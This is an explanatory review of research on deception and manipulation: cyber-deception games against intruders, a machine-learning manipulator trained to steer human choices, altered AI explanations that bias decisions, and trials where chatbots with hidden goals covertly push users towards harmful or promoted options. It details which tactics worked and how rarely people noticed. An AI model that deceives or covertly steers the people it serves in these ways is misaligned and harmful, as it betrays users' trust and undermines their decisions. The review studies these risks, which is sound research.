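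A manipulator may also gain by withholding news. In another of Feinberg's examples, a baker has to deliver to a café on Monday, and the café owner learns that roadworks give the delivery a 50 percent chance of failing. If he tells the baker, she can invoke a clause in their contract and deliver on Tuesday at full price, in which case she gains 3 and he loses 2. If he says nothing, she tries on Monday and both break even on average, so his silence leaves him 2 better off and her 3 worse off. But the plan fails if the baker has an employee the café owner has never heard of, who is near the roadworks and texts her about them.

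*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) points out that unawareness can last when nobody gains by ending it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) finds the same incentive in contracts. One side writes a menu of contracts without having thought of every type of partner it might face. A partner who knows of the missing types may do best to say nothing and choose from the menu as it stands.

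These gains may not be repeatable, because once the opponent has shown scissors, the player who always chose paper knows that scissors exists. Game theorists often justify equilibrium by arguing that players learn each other's strategies through repeated play, but Schipper notes that a player who meets a move for the first time can't have learned anything about how others use it.

### A defender who changes the game

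Yang and Zhu study a network defender who tries to avoid this problem by changing the deception before the intruder has worked it out. At the lower level of their two-level model, an intruder moves through a network in stages. Both players can see the intruder's position, but only the defender knows the mode, meaning which deception, if any, is active. The mode affects how likely each pair of actions is to let the intruder advance. At the upper level, the defender decides when to change the mode.

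The intruder starts with a probability for each mode and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing where each stage leads. For each mode θ, the intruder calculates the likelihood *L*(θ) of ending up in the new position:

*L*(θ) = sum over all pairs of actions of (chance that the defender takes its action in mode θ × chance that the intruder takes its action × chance that these actions lead to the new position in mode θ)

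new belief in θ = *L*(θ) × old belief in θ / sum of *L*(θ′) × old belief in θ′ over all modes θ′

This update is for planning. During play, the intruder also sees which actions both sides took, so the update uses only that pair of actions.

Yang and Zhu measure how long a deception lasts by its window of superiority, which they define in two ways. The window of belief superiority is a run of stages in which the intruder's belief in the true mode stays at or below a threshold η. The window of uncertainty superiority is a run of stages in which the intruder's uncertainty, measured by entropy, stays at or above a threshold ζ. Entropy is −∑ *b*(θ) log *b*(θ), where *b*(θ) is the belief in mode θ. It is 0 when the intruder is certain and highest when the intruder considers all modes equally likely.

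The two windows can start and end at different times. Suppose a decoy is active, but the intruder initially thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of one. The intruder fails to advance in 80 percent of stages with a decoy and 40 percent without one, so each failure doubles the intruder's estimate of the odds of a decoy.

| Failures in a row | Belief in the decoy | Uncertainty (bits) | Belief window (η = 50%) | Uncertainty window (ζ = 0.8) |
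|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.47 | Open | Closed |
| 1 | 18% | 0.68 | Open | Closed |
| 2 | 31% | 0.89 | Open | Open |
| 3 | 47% | 1.00 | Open | Open |
| 4 | 64% | 0.94 | Closed | Open |
| 5 | 78% | 0.76 | Closed | Closed |

At the start, the intruder is confident and wrong. This is ideal for the defender, even though the uncertainty window is closed. The belief window is therefore a better measure of successful deception, while the uncertainty window is better for measuring confusion. Neither measures what the intruder does. Rushing and colleagues would judge superiority by delays and errors in the opponent's decisions. By that standard, the intruder is losing if they are 78 percent sure that a system is a decoy but still waste an hour checking it.

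### When to switch

The defender can activate a new deception only a limited number of times, and can't reuse an old one, because the intruder would recognise it. Yang and Zhu find the best schedule by working backwards from the last stage, where the payoff depends only on how far the intruder has got. At each earlier stage, the defender compares two values:

- staying, which is worth this stage's payoff plus the average value of the next stage in the same mode
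- switching, which is worth the same sum for the best unused mode, with one fewer switch left

The defender picks the option with the larger value, or stays in the current mode if no switches remain. A playbook records the best decision for every combination of stage, position, belief, current mode and remaining switches.

A simplified example shows why timing matters. Suppose an intruder is one step from a critical file with three stages left, and the defender can switch decoys once. The current decoy will fool the intruder for one more stage, and a new one would for two. In each stage, the intruder has a 20 percent chance of reaching the file if fooled and a 60 percent chance if not. If the intruder reaches the file, the defender's loss is 100.

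1. In the last stage, the defender's average loss is 20 if the intruder is fooled and 60 if not.
2. In the middle stage, the old decoy no longer works. If the defender still has the switch and uses it now, the new decoy covers both remaining stages, and the average loss is 36. Waiting would raise it to 68. If the defender has already switched in the first stage, the new decoy is about to wear out, and the loss is also 68.
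3. In the first stage, switching therefore leads to an average loss of 74.4, and staying to one of 48.8. The defender should stay, then switch in the middle stage.

Switching in the first stage would discard the old decoy while it still had some use, and waiting until the last stage would leave the file exposed in the middle one. Either mistake raises the average loss to 74.4.

### The simulation

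Yang and Zhu tested their method on a simulated company network with five positions: a web server, the IT site, the finance or HR site, the developers' site and the site with the critical asset. The defence had three modes: no deception, a basic deception such as a banner with false information, and a sophisticated one such as fake data paths. The defender earned between 0 and 10 in each stage. At the end, the defender received 100 if the intruder was still at the web server, 50, 10 or 0 for the next three positions respectively, and −100 if the intruder had reached the asset.

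The planning calculations assumed that the intruder stayed in the network for 5, 10 or 20 stages and that the defender could switch modes up to twice. The defender's expected payoff fell the longer the intruder stayed and rose with each extra switch. Over 20 stages, the defender expected a loss if it stayed in any single mode, a gain with one switch and a larger gain with two.

Yang and Zhu then simulated each scenario 200 times, with a lifetime of 10 stages. The defender always lost with no deception, lost more than half the time when using the basic deception throughout, and lost more than a quarter of the time when using the sophisticated one throughout. When the defender had only one switch, the best plan was to bring in the sophisticated deception at stage 1 or 2. The defender always won with two switches at the times the method chose, and did worse with two at even intervals.

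Yang and Zhu compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which alternating between two losing games can produce a win. Here the explanation is simpler. Each deception works well at first and badly once the intruder sees through it, so a defender who keeps changing deceptions plays only the good part of each. Suppose that each decoy fools the intruder for four stages, with the same 20 and 60 percent chances of advancing as before. Over ten stages, using Yang and Zhu's final payoffs and ignoring the rewards along the way, the results would be:

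| Decoys used in turn | Chance that the intruder reaches the asset | Defender's average final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | −72 |
| 2 | 29% | −16 |
| 3 | 12% | +15 |

Any one of these decoys loses on its own, but three in succession win.

The defender earned most against intruders with base-rate neglect, less against those with confirmation bias and least against Bayesian intruders, but this ranking comes from runs with two switches and may not hold in other networks. In the decoy example above, a Bayesian intruder needs four failures before thinking a decoy more likely than not. An intruder with confirmation bias, at the strength Yang and Zhu used, needs six. An intruder with base-rate neglect needs only one, which raises its belief that it faces a decoy to 67 percent. This intruder is easy to fool only if the defender can also supply reassuring clues, since one successful advance brings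 that belief back down to 25 percent. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that base-rate neglect can also help an intruder notice real warning signs sooner.

### How much of the result is assumed?

No people played this game, and Yang and Zhu set its probabilities by hand, although the network and the general form of the probabilities come from experiments with human attackers on cyber ranges (practice networks for security exercises). Some findings follow directly from these choices. For example, when the intruder's approach suits the active mode and the defender's doesn't, the intruder has an 80 percent chance of advancing against no deception, 70 percent against basic deception and 60 percent against sophisticated deception. Because sophisticated deception slows even an intruder who has correctly identified it, its better results are unsurprising.

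Part of deception's value also comes from how the planning payoff is defined. In each stage, it counts the defender's reward only if the intruder's belief in the true mode is at or below η, so blocking an intruder who knows the mode adds nothing. Without a switch, the rewards stop once the intruder has worked out the mode, whereas a switch starts them again. This makes switching look better than it would if the plan counted every successful defence. The simulated runs are better evidence because Yang and Zhu score them by simply adding up the stage rewards and the final payoff, but the playbook behind them still comes from the planning payoff.

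Yang and Zhu describe the intruder as unaware of the deception, but an intruder who assigns a probability to each mode is only unsure. A strictly unaware intruder would not consider deceptive modes at all. Such an intruder would attribute every failure to bad luck or good security, so gradual learning would never end the defender's advantage. The advantage would end only if something made the intruder think of deception, and it might then end suddenly.

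The intruder does overlook that the mode can change. The belief update treats the mode as fixed, so the intruder counts evidence from before a switch as evidence about the mode after it. Suppose the intruder in the decoy example advances twice while no decoy is active. The intruder's belief in a decoy falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the defender then activates one, the intruder needs seven failures in a row, instead of four, to think a decoy more likely than not. An intruder who allowed for a 10 percent chance of a new decoy at each later stage would need only three. Yang and Zhu's model does not include such an intruder, although a professional who had seen defenders rotate decoys might well reason this way.

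To use the playbook, the defender must know what the intruder believes at every stage, which requires knowing the intruder's initial beliefs and how they change. Yang and Zhu leave for future work the case where the defender doesn't know the intruder's bias.

### From the intruder to the fraud victim

Yang and Zhu compare their defender's methods to phishing, and much of the model also applies to a fraudster and a victim. The position is how far the victim has gone towards paying, from answering the call to trusting the caller, giving account details and finally sending money. The mode is the fraudster's story, such as a call from the bank's security team or an investment tip. The window of superiority is the time before the victim realises the story is false. A switch is a new story, perhaps from a second caller who offers to recover the money the first one took.

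A fraudster, however, gains by hurrying the victim, whereas a network defender gains by wasting the intruder's time. The defender has to keep the intruder away from the asset for the intruder's whole stay, which may take several deceptions. The fraudster wants the victim to advance, and needs only one deception that lasts long enough for a payment. The limit on switches also matters less to the fraudster, who can reuse a story on the next victim.

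Several other assumptions would have to change. Yang and Zhu's intruder stays for a fixed number of stages, but a victim can hang up. Their defender configures the whole network, while a fraudster usually controls only one channel, and the victim can call the bank on another. Such outside evidence could be included using Zhang and colleagues' model, in which a detector that neither player controls raises an alarm more often when a message is false than when it is true. If it detects 80 percent of false messages, a fraudster who must send three has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding every alarm.

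The payoffs would change as well. Yang and Zhu have the intruder gain exactly what the defender loses in each stage, but a fraud victim may lose far more than the fraudster gains. Refusing every call would also harm the victim, who has honest callers to deal with. Finally, many victims may be unaware in the strict sense. A person who has never heard of fake bank calls has no estimate of the chance of fraud, not even a low one such as 2 percent, and learns nothing from the fraudster's failure to offer proof of identity.

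## Can a machine find and use people's weak points?

In most of the models so far, somebody first had to write the target's weakness, such as base-rate neglect or a limited number of steps of reasoning, as a formula. With enough records of how people choose, a machine can learn to predict their choices and then search for inputs that lead to a particular result, without anyone naming the bias involved. Żychowski and Mańdziuk did something similar with simulated attackers, and Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did it with people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

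### Practising on an imitation

A program that learns by trial and error can need hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than volunteers could supply. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore let their program practise on an imitation of people:

1. They recorded people doing a task in its ordinary form and trained a small neural network to imitate them. From a person's choices and rewards so far, the network calculates a probability for each possible next choice. Training minimises the sum of −log(*p*) over all recorded choices, where *p* is the probability the network gave to what the person actually did. Choices that the network had rated as unlikely add most to this sum.
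2. They froze the imitation and trained a second program, the manipulator, against it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn it the most points. The manipulator earned points when the imitation behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. They tested the manipulator on new people. In two of the three experiments, the imitation followed each person's play and gave the manipulator a running summary of that person's history.

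Dezfouli and colleagues gave the imitations only three to ten units of memory because a manipulator pushes people into situations that the training records don't cover, where a network's predictions can be badly wrong.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. A smiley face earned them one cent and a sad face earned nothing. Before each choice, the manipulator decided whether each square would pay, but the person saw only the result for the square they picked. Over the game, the manipulator had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. It earned points when people picked one of the squares, the target.

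The 157 participants picked the target 70 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with the even split that equal rewards might suggest, not with a second group of players. The imitation, which they had trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study, picked the target 76.4 percent of the time, so real people were somewhat harder to steer.

The manipulator gained control over which square people chose, but this probably cost them little money. Someone who tossed a coin before every choice would collect half of the 50 rewards on average, or 25 cents. Always picking the target would also earn 25 cents.

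The second experiment tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, people saw one of two shapes. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared in 90 percent of trials, and hold back for the rare one, which appeared in the other 35. The manipulator controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player. The 139 people who saw the manipulator's order made 11.7 errors on average, 23 percent more than the 9.5 made by people who saw a random order.

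The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns a share of the tripled sum. The investor gains from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of that sum. People played the investor and the manipulator played the trustee. The imitation was based on the choices of 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. They generally invested more after a generous repayment.

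One version of the manipulator, which earned points for its own profit, made significantly more than the random trustee against 209 people. It started with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75 percent. On an investment of 4 units, a 75 percent repayment costs the trustee only 9 units, while a later investment of 20 is worth 60 to a trustee who keeps it all.

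Another version used the same method but earned points for making the two players' total earnings equal. Against 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking version. When the investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30 percent, leaving each player with roughly 20 units for the round. When the investor sent fewer than 5, no repayment could make the round equal, because the investor would be ahead even if the trustee kept everything. The fair version therefore also repaid generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments, but it then shared the proceeds.

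In the self-control task and the trust game, the comparison groups had played earlier to supply the training data, so Dezfouli and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. Some of the difference between the groups' results could therefore come from who took part in each.

### What the manipulator had found

A reward on the square that a person doesn't pick uses up the quota without the person ever seeing it. In the two-square game, the manipulator's basic plan was to reward the target when the person was likely to pick it, and the other square when they were not. Simulated games against the imitation show several tactics:

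- The manipulator rewarded the target again and again at the start. Once the player had settled on it, the manipulator used up the other square's rewards unseen.
- It then rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved rewards for later.
- If the player strayed to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.
- Some players would try the other square, win nothing and go straight back to the target. The manipulator placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

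In the self-control task, the manipulator put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes. It did not bunch them all together, which would probably have helped people because they would have had to stay alert only briefly.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained another manipulator against Q-learning to find out whether the tactics in the two-square game were specific to people. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates what each option is worth and, after each choice, moves the estimate for the chosen option towards the reward it received. The manipulator made Q-learners pick the target 73.4 percent of the time, but its tactics differed from those used on people. For the first half of the game, it gave the target a few rewards and the other square none. Towards the end, it used up the other square's rewards while rewarding the target more often to cancel out their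 effect.

The researchers then swapped the two manipulators, using simulated players. The one trained on people got Q-learners to pick the target only 55.2 percent of the time. The one trained on Q-learners reached 58.1 percent against the imitation of people. The tactic of rewarding a square just after the player has left it may partly explain these results. It works only on players who leave as soon as a square gives no reward. A Q-learner may lower its estimate only slightly after one failure, so it could stay and collect the reward it was meant to miss.

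The manipulator had therefore found something particular to how people learn, but it could not produce an explanation of what it was. Dezfouli and colleagues leave open how its tactics relate to the biases psychologists have already named.

### Explanations that change decisions

The same approach works on people who take advice from an AI system. These systems often explain a recommendation by scoring how much each fact contributed to it. For example, a system that predicts a person's income might give high scores to education and working hours. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed these scores without changing the recommendation.

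Researchers used four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each task, they trained a neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The networks predicted 65 to 79 percent of decisions correctly. The researchers then started from random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The scores' total had to support the AI's recommendation, but the scores otherwise needed no connection to how the AI had reached it.

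In the hostile version, the scores pushed people to favour one group over another, for example by rating Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. Li and Yin showed these scores to 310 people and compared their decisions with those of 603 people who saw explanations from two standard methods. Everyone doing the same task received the same recommendations. The altered scores made decisions significantly less fair on one of two measures in three tasks: wrong "yes" answers in the income and reoffending tasks, and wrong "no" answers in the text-bias task. The effect in the toxicity task was marginal.

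People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones, but each person saw only one kind and so could not compare the two. A benign version, which steered people towards the answer most likely to be right, made decisions more accurate in every task except toxicity, where people already scored above 80 percent. People did not notice anything odd about that version either.

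Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation in ordinary sentences. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had explanations the researchers had designed to persuade. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based their rating on.

| Main basis for trust | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
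|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People relied on the explanation in about 65 percent of cases, and in those cases they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Fan and colleagues conclude that knowledge offers some protection. That protection looks limited in the table, because people who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than the others did but trusted wrong answers nearly as much. The study measured the trust people reported, and they may act differently.

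The most persuasive explanations sounded as if an expert had written them, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and emotional language generally worked less well. People trusted wrong answers much less on easy questions than on hard ones.

People's trust fell gradually as they kept spotting errors, and a run of right answers restored it. This could limit a manipulator. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, points out that an attacker who causes too many visible errors loses the target's trust and any further influence. In its simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and a few well-timed ones could do more. The profit-seeking trustee similarly repaid generously before it exploited anyone.

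### Advisers with hidden goals

A language model can steer people through conversation. In several trials since 2025, researchers have given a model a goal hidden from its user and measured how far the user moved towards it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People discussed each decision with a neutral assistant, an assistant that secretly promoted harmful options, or one that did the same with a set of established psychological tactics available.

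In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. Some people used an ordinary search page with promoted books at the top, while others talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to choose a promoted book.

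In two other trials, everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, but only some people received help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. About half saw on-screen notes about the chatbot's tactics and possible motives during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, brand favouritism and similar techniques. Some received warnings as the manipulation happened.

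| Trial | What the researchers measured | Manipulative chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Switches to a harmful option | 61.4% | 28.3% with a neutral assistant |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Switches to a harmful option | 42.3% | 12.8% with a neutral assistant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choice of a promoted book | 61.2% | 22.4% with a search page |
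| Smith and colleagues | Shift in belief towards the hidden goal, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 points | 3.3 points with live disclosures |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Agreement with steered recommendations | 71.7% | 53.7% with timely warnings |

Sabour and colleagues' abstract gives the neutral assistant's figure for purchases as 35.8 percent, which would still leave a gap of about 26 points. The assistants with a hidden goal also deprived people of good advice. People switched to the best option in 31.7 percent of cases after talking about purchases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5 percent with either manipulative one.

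In the book trial, 26.8 percent of people chose a promoted book when a chatbot listed those books first but described them neutrally, not significantly more than with the search page. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than from conversation itself. The five language models in the trial did not differ significantly, though newer models have since replaced them.

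The last two trials had no group with an honest chatbot, so they measure the effect of the warnings, not the full effect of the manipulation. Smith and colleagues also offered people topics on which their belief and confidence had been lowest. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again, which may explain part of the 15.3-point shift. This rise would affect both groups alike, so it would not explain the 12-point difference between them.

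*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding comparison. In nine studies, Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider public policies, investments or food supplements. Some discussed the topic with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side. The comparison group read cards that also argued for only one side, so any difference between the groups reflects what the conversation added to one-sided text.

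The model had the strongest effect on investments, where it changed people's choices more often than the cards did and made them more likely to stake bonus money on the result. On public policy, it changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. The effects were weakest for supplements, where one version of the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The supplement cards were written as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain this. Results also varied by country, especially between India and the other two, so findings from one country might not apply to another.

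### Do people notice?

Most people did not notice, although the trials measured this in different ways. After people had chosen a book, Salvi and colleagues asked them whether the system had been biased. Only 22.3 percent of those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot said yes, and 14.6 percent did when the researchers had told the chatbot to hide its intent. People who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the hard part was suspecting bias in the first place.

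Sabour and colleagues counted how many people mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Among people who discussed purchases, 13.2 percent did so with a manipulative assistant and 28.9 percent with one that used psychological tactics. Among people who discussed emotional problems, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 percent. Between 76 and 87 percent still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

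In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trial, participants could flag suspicious replies as they read, but 80 percent flagged none of the manipulative ones. As a group, participants flagged only 4 percent of replies that used flattery or excessive agreement, and followed the steered recommendation in 77 percent of those cases. They flagged 14 percent of replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or experiences, but still followed the recommendation 73.3 percent of the time.

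The timely warnings reduced agreement by 18 points without making people flag significantly more replies, which suggests that noticing manipulation and resisting it are partly separate. But each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest increase in flagging.

Smith and colleagues found that even with the chatbot's tactics labelled on the screen, people questioned its motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages. They argued with the content of its advice about six times as often, and in 40.5 percent of messages they offered no resistance. The more often people went along with the chatbot, the further they tended to shift towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28). Those who argued with its claims or expressed disbelief tended to shift less. Questioning its motives had no clear connection with the direction of the shift. These correlations don't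 establish that arguing protects anyone, because people who disagreed from the start would also have argued more.

Manipulation is hard to identify even for people who are looking for it. Two researchers on Smith and colleagues' team independently labelled the tactics in 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. The experiment's own labels were available only because, before writing each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use, which a real manipulator would not do.

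### Tailored manipulation and plain persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation bypasses the target's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Their measure of success counts both kinds of influence, so a person who moved towards the model's hidden goal may have been persuaded by a good argument.

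Models that used manipulative tactics more often were generally no more successful, which suggests that these tactics were not responsible for most of the effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave one version of the model only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They told another version to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy studies, these tactics appeared in 8.8 percent of the first version's replies and 30.3 percent of the second's, but the two were equally effective. The second version did better on only one measure for investments and in some comparisons for supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged other people or groups were more likely to.

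Sabour and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from adding psychological tactics. People switched to harmful options in 59.6 percent of purchase decisions with the tactics and 61.4 percent without them. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. They used several existing methods to detect manipulative language in the conversations, but the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed.

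The chatbot could also influence people without secrecy. When Salvi and colleagues told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, a drop that was not statistically significant. When they told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7 percent because the chatbot persuaded less forcefully. A manipulator therefore has to give up some influence to lower the risk of discovery.

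Unequal treatment of the options best predicted success in the book trial. People were more likely to choose a promoted book if the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Matching a promoted book to the reader's tastes also helped, but less. Outright false claims were rare. The chatbot's method resembles the prosecutor's choice of evidence more than lying, although the judge, unlike the readers, knew how the prosecutor had chosen the evidence.

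Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two studies. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation had only a small effect, and the number of facts the model supplied mattered most. The two studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

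Dezfouli and colleagues' swap test provides better evidence for tailoring to people in general. In simulation, the manipulator trained on people did 18 points better against the imitation than the one trained on Q-learners. But their experiments do not show how much following each player's history helped. In the self-control task, using the same plan for everyone was enough to increase errors.

### Small stakes and short conversations

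These experiments show that machines can steer people in tasks that last minutes and involve little money. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents, plus a cent for each smiley face or unit they earned. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study made hypothetical decisions. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, participants in the United States could give up at most a $3 bonus, and the model significantly increased financial commitments only in the investment task.

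To make the choice more like a real purchase, Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. About a third kept the book, and this share was similar for people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot and people who had used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people who had kept a promoted book still wanted it, which suggests that the chatbot had made them like it. But a novel costing a few dollars is easy to like, and choosing the wrong one does little harm.

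None of these trials followed people for weeks or months, so they can't show that a hidden adviser could control someone's choices over time. Other research gives some reason for concern. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which AI advice had a lasting effect on beliefs, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a national trial of 6,474 people in which up to 79 percent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships. Neither study involved an AI with a hidden harmful goal. People making important decisions also have more time to consult others and more reason to check the advice.

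Dezfouli and colleagues trained their manipulator against an imitation of its users, whereas the chatbots in the conversational trials were given only written instructions. Such an imitation would be harder to build for open conversation than for a choice between two squares. When Shen and colleagues asked leading language models to predict how far each person's belief would shift, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, so they accounted for only about 10 to 25 percent of the differences between people.

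## Can a defender exploit an attacker's biases, and can the attacker fake them?

Network defenders also try to steer people, in their case intruders who expect tricks. Researchers have tested whether intruders' predictable errors make them easier to stop, using online volunteers in simple games and skilled hackers on realistic networks.

### Guards and false warnings

A defender usually has more to protect than it can watch. In a security game, the defender divides a few guards among many places at random. The attacker learns how often the guards watch each place, then picks a place to attack. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) describes how defenders have used such games to protect ports, schedule air marshals and deter poachers.

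In their own version, the player is an employee who tries to steal data from six computers. Two security analysts can each watch one computer at a time. These are the computers in the first round:

| Computer | Points for a theft | Points lost if caught | Chance that an analyst is watching | Average points per attack | Chance of a false warning if nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 22% | 1.3 | 14% |
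| 2 | 8 | 5 | 51% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 42% | 1.4 | 72% |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 40% | 1.4 | 74% |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 8% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 36% | 1.4 | 56% |

The analysts' schedule comes from the game's Stackelberg equilibrium, which makes all six computers about equally attractive to attack. Without warnings, a rational employee would attack every time, because attacking any computer has a positive expected payoff.

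Once the player has picked a computer, a message may warn that an analyst is watching it. The player then goes ahead or withdraws for 0 points. The warning always appears when an analyst is watching. When nobody is watching, it appears with probability

(penalty × *m*) / (reward × (1 − *m*)),

where *m* is the chance that an analyst is watching.

In 100 attempts on computer 6, an analyst is watching in 36, and the player sees a warning each time. The player also sees a false warning in 36 of the other 64. A warning is therefore true half the time, so attacking after one is equally likely to win or lose 5 points. That averages 0, the same as withdrawing. The theory assumes that a rational player breaks this tie by withdrawing. The player would then attack only in the 28 cases without a warning, reducing thefts from 64 to 28.

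The prosecutor used the same method on the judge, presenting evidence just strong enough to convict. Like the judge, the player ends up no better or worse off, because 28 certain thefts earn 140 points, the same as 64 thefts and 36 losses. The defender still gains, because its goal is fewer thefts, and there are now 28 instead of 64.

### Players who attacked anyway

Cranford and colleagues paid online workers $1, plus two cents per point, to play 100 turns. A rational player who saw warnings would attack on a third of turns, averaged over all the computers.

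| Warnings | Players | Predicted attack rate | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Some false | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Some false, with the share of false ones shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Players went ahead with an attack after nearly three-quarters of warnings, though the theory predicted they never would. The warnings still helped, because players attacked unwatched computers about 80 percent of the time, compared with almost every time without warnings. Telling players how often the warnings were false made no significant difference. Cranford and colleagues ran the three groups at different times, so some of the differences between the groups could come from who took part.

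On average, players lose nothing by attacking after a warning, and the groups' total scores did not differ significantly. The prediction of 33 percent depends on how players choose between attacking and not attacking when the two are tied. Under quantal response, they pick each option half the time. A player who did this after every warning, and always attacked without one, would attack on 67 percent of turns. Ordinary noise could therefore explain most, but not all, of the gap between the predicted and observed attack rates.

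### How memory can produce the extra attacks

Cranford and colleagues explain the behaviour with instance-based learning, a model in which people decide by recalling similar experiences. After a warning, the simulated player works as follows:

1. It recalls earlier turns on which it saw a warning. It ignores the computer's reward and penalty, because the warning message covered them on the screen.
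2. It gives each memory a weight of 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time since the event, with some random noise. A memory four turns old counts half as much as one from the previous turn.
3. It averages the remembered results and attacks if the average is above zero.
4. It stores two new memories, one of the result it expected and one of the result it got.

The last step creates a form of confirmation bias. Suppose a player's only memory of a warning is a theft worth 5 points. At the next warning, the player expects 5, attacks and loses 5. If the player stored only real results and weighted them equally, the average would now be 0 and the player would withdraw. But the player also stores the expectation, so the memories are 5, 5 and −5, which average 1.7, and the player attacks again.

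In *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), a version of the model that stored only real results attacked on about 49 percent of turns. The full version, which also stored expected results, attacked on about 79 percent, as people did. It also explains why a few people almost always obeyed the warnings. An attacker who expects to lose withdraws, stores that expectation and never discovers that the warning was false.

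The model's average error was about 4 percentage points, and it reproduced the wide differences between players. But the researchers had revised it after seeing how people played, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. To track individual players, they also replaced the model's memories with each player's actual choices and results. It then correctly predicted 86 to 91 percent of choices in each round, compared with about 79 percent for always guessing "attack".

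### Adapting the warnings to each player

False warnings stop deterring a player who has attacked and found nobody watching. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to rebuild trust by sending some players only true warnings for ten turns at a time. Before each block of ten turns, a program estimated from past choices how likely the player was to attack after a warning. It chose only true warnings for that block if this seemed likely to prevent more attacks later than it would add at first.

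In a test of the program on 99 people, players obeyed warnings more often, but the defender's results improved only marginally. Honesty hurts the defender because a player who sees no warning then knows that nobody is watching. On computer 6, a rational player would steal 64 times in 100 during an honest block, compared with 28 during a deceptive one.

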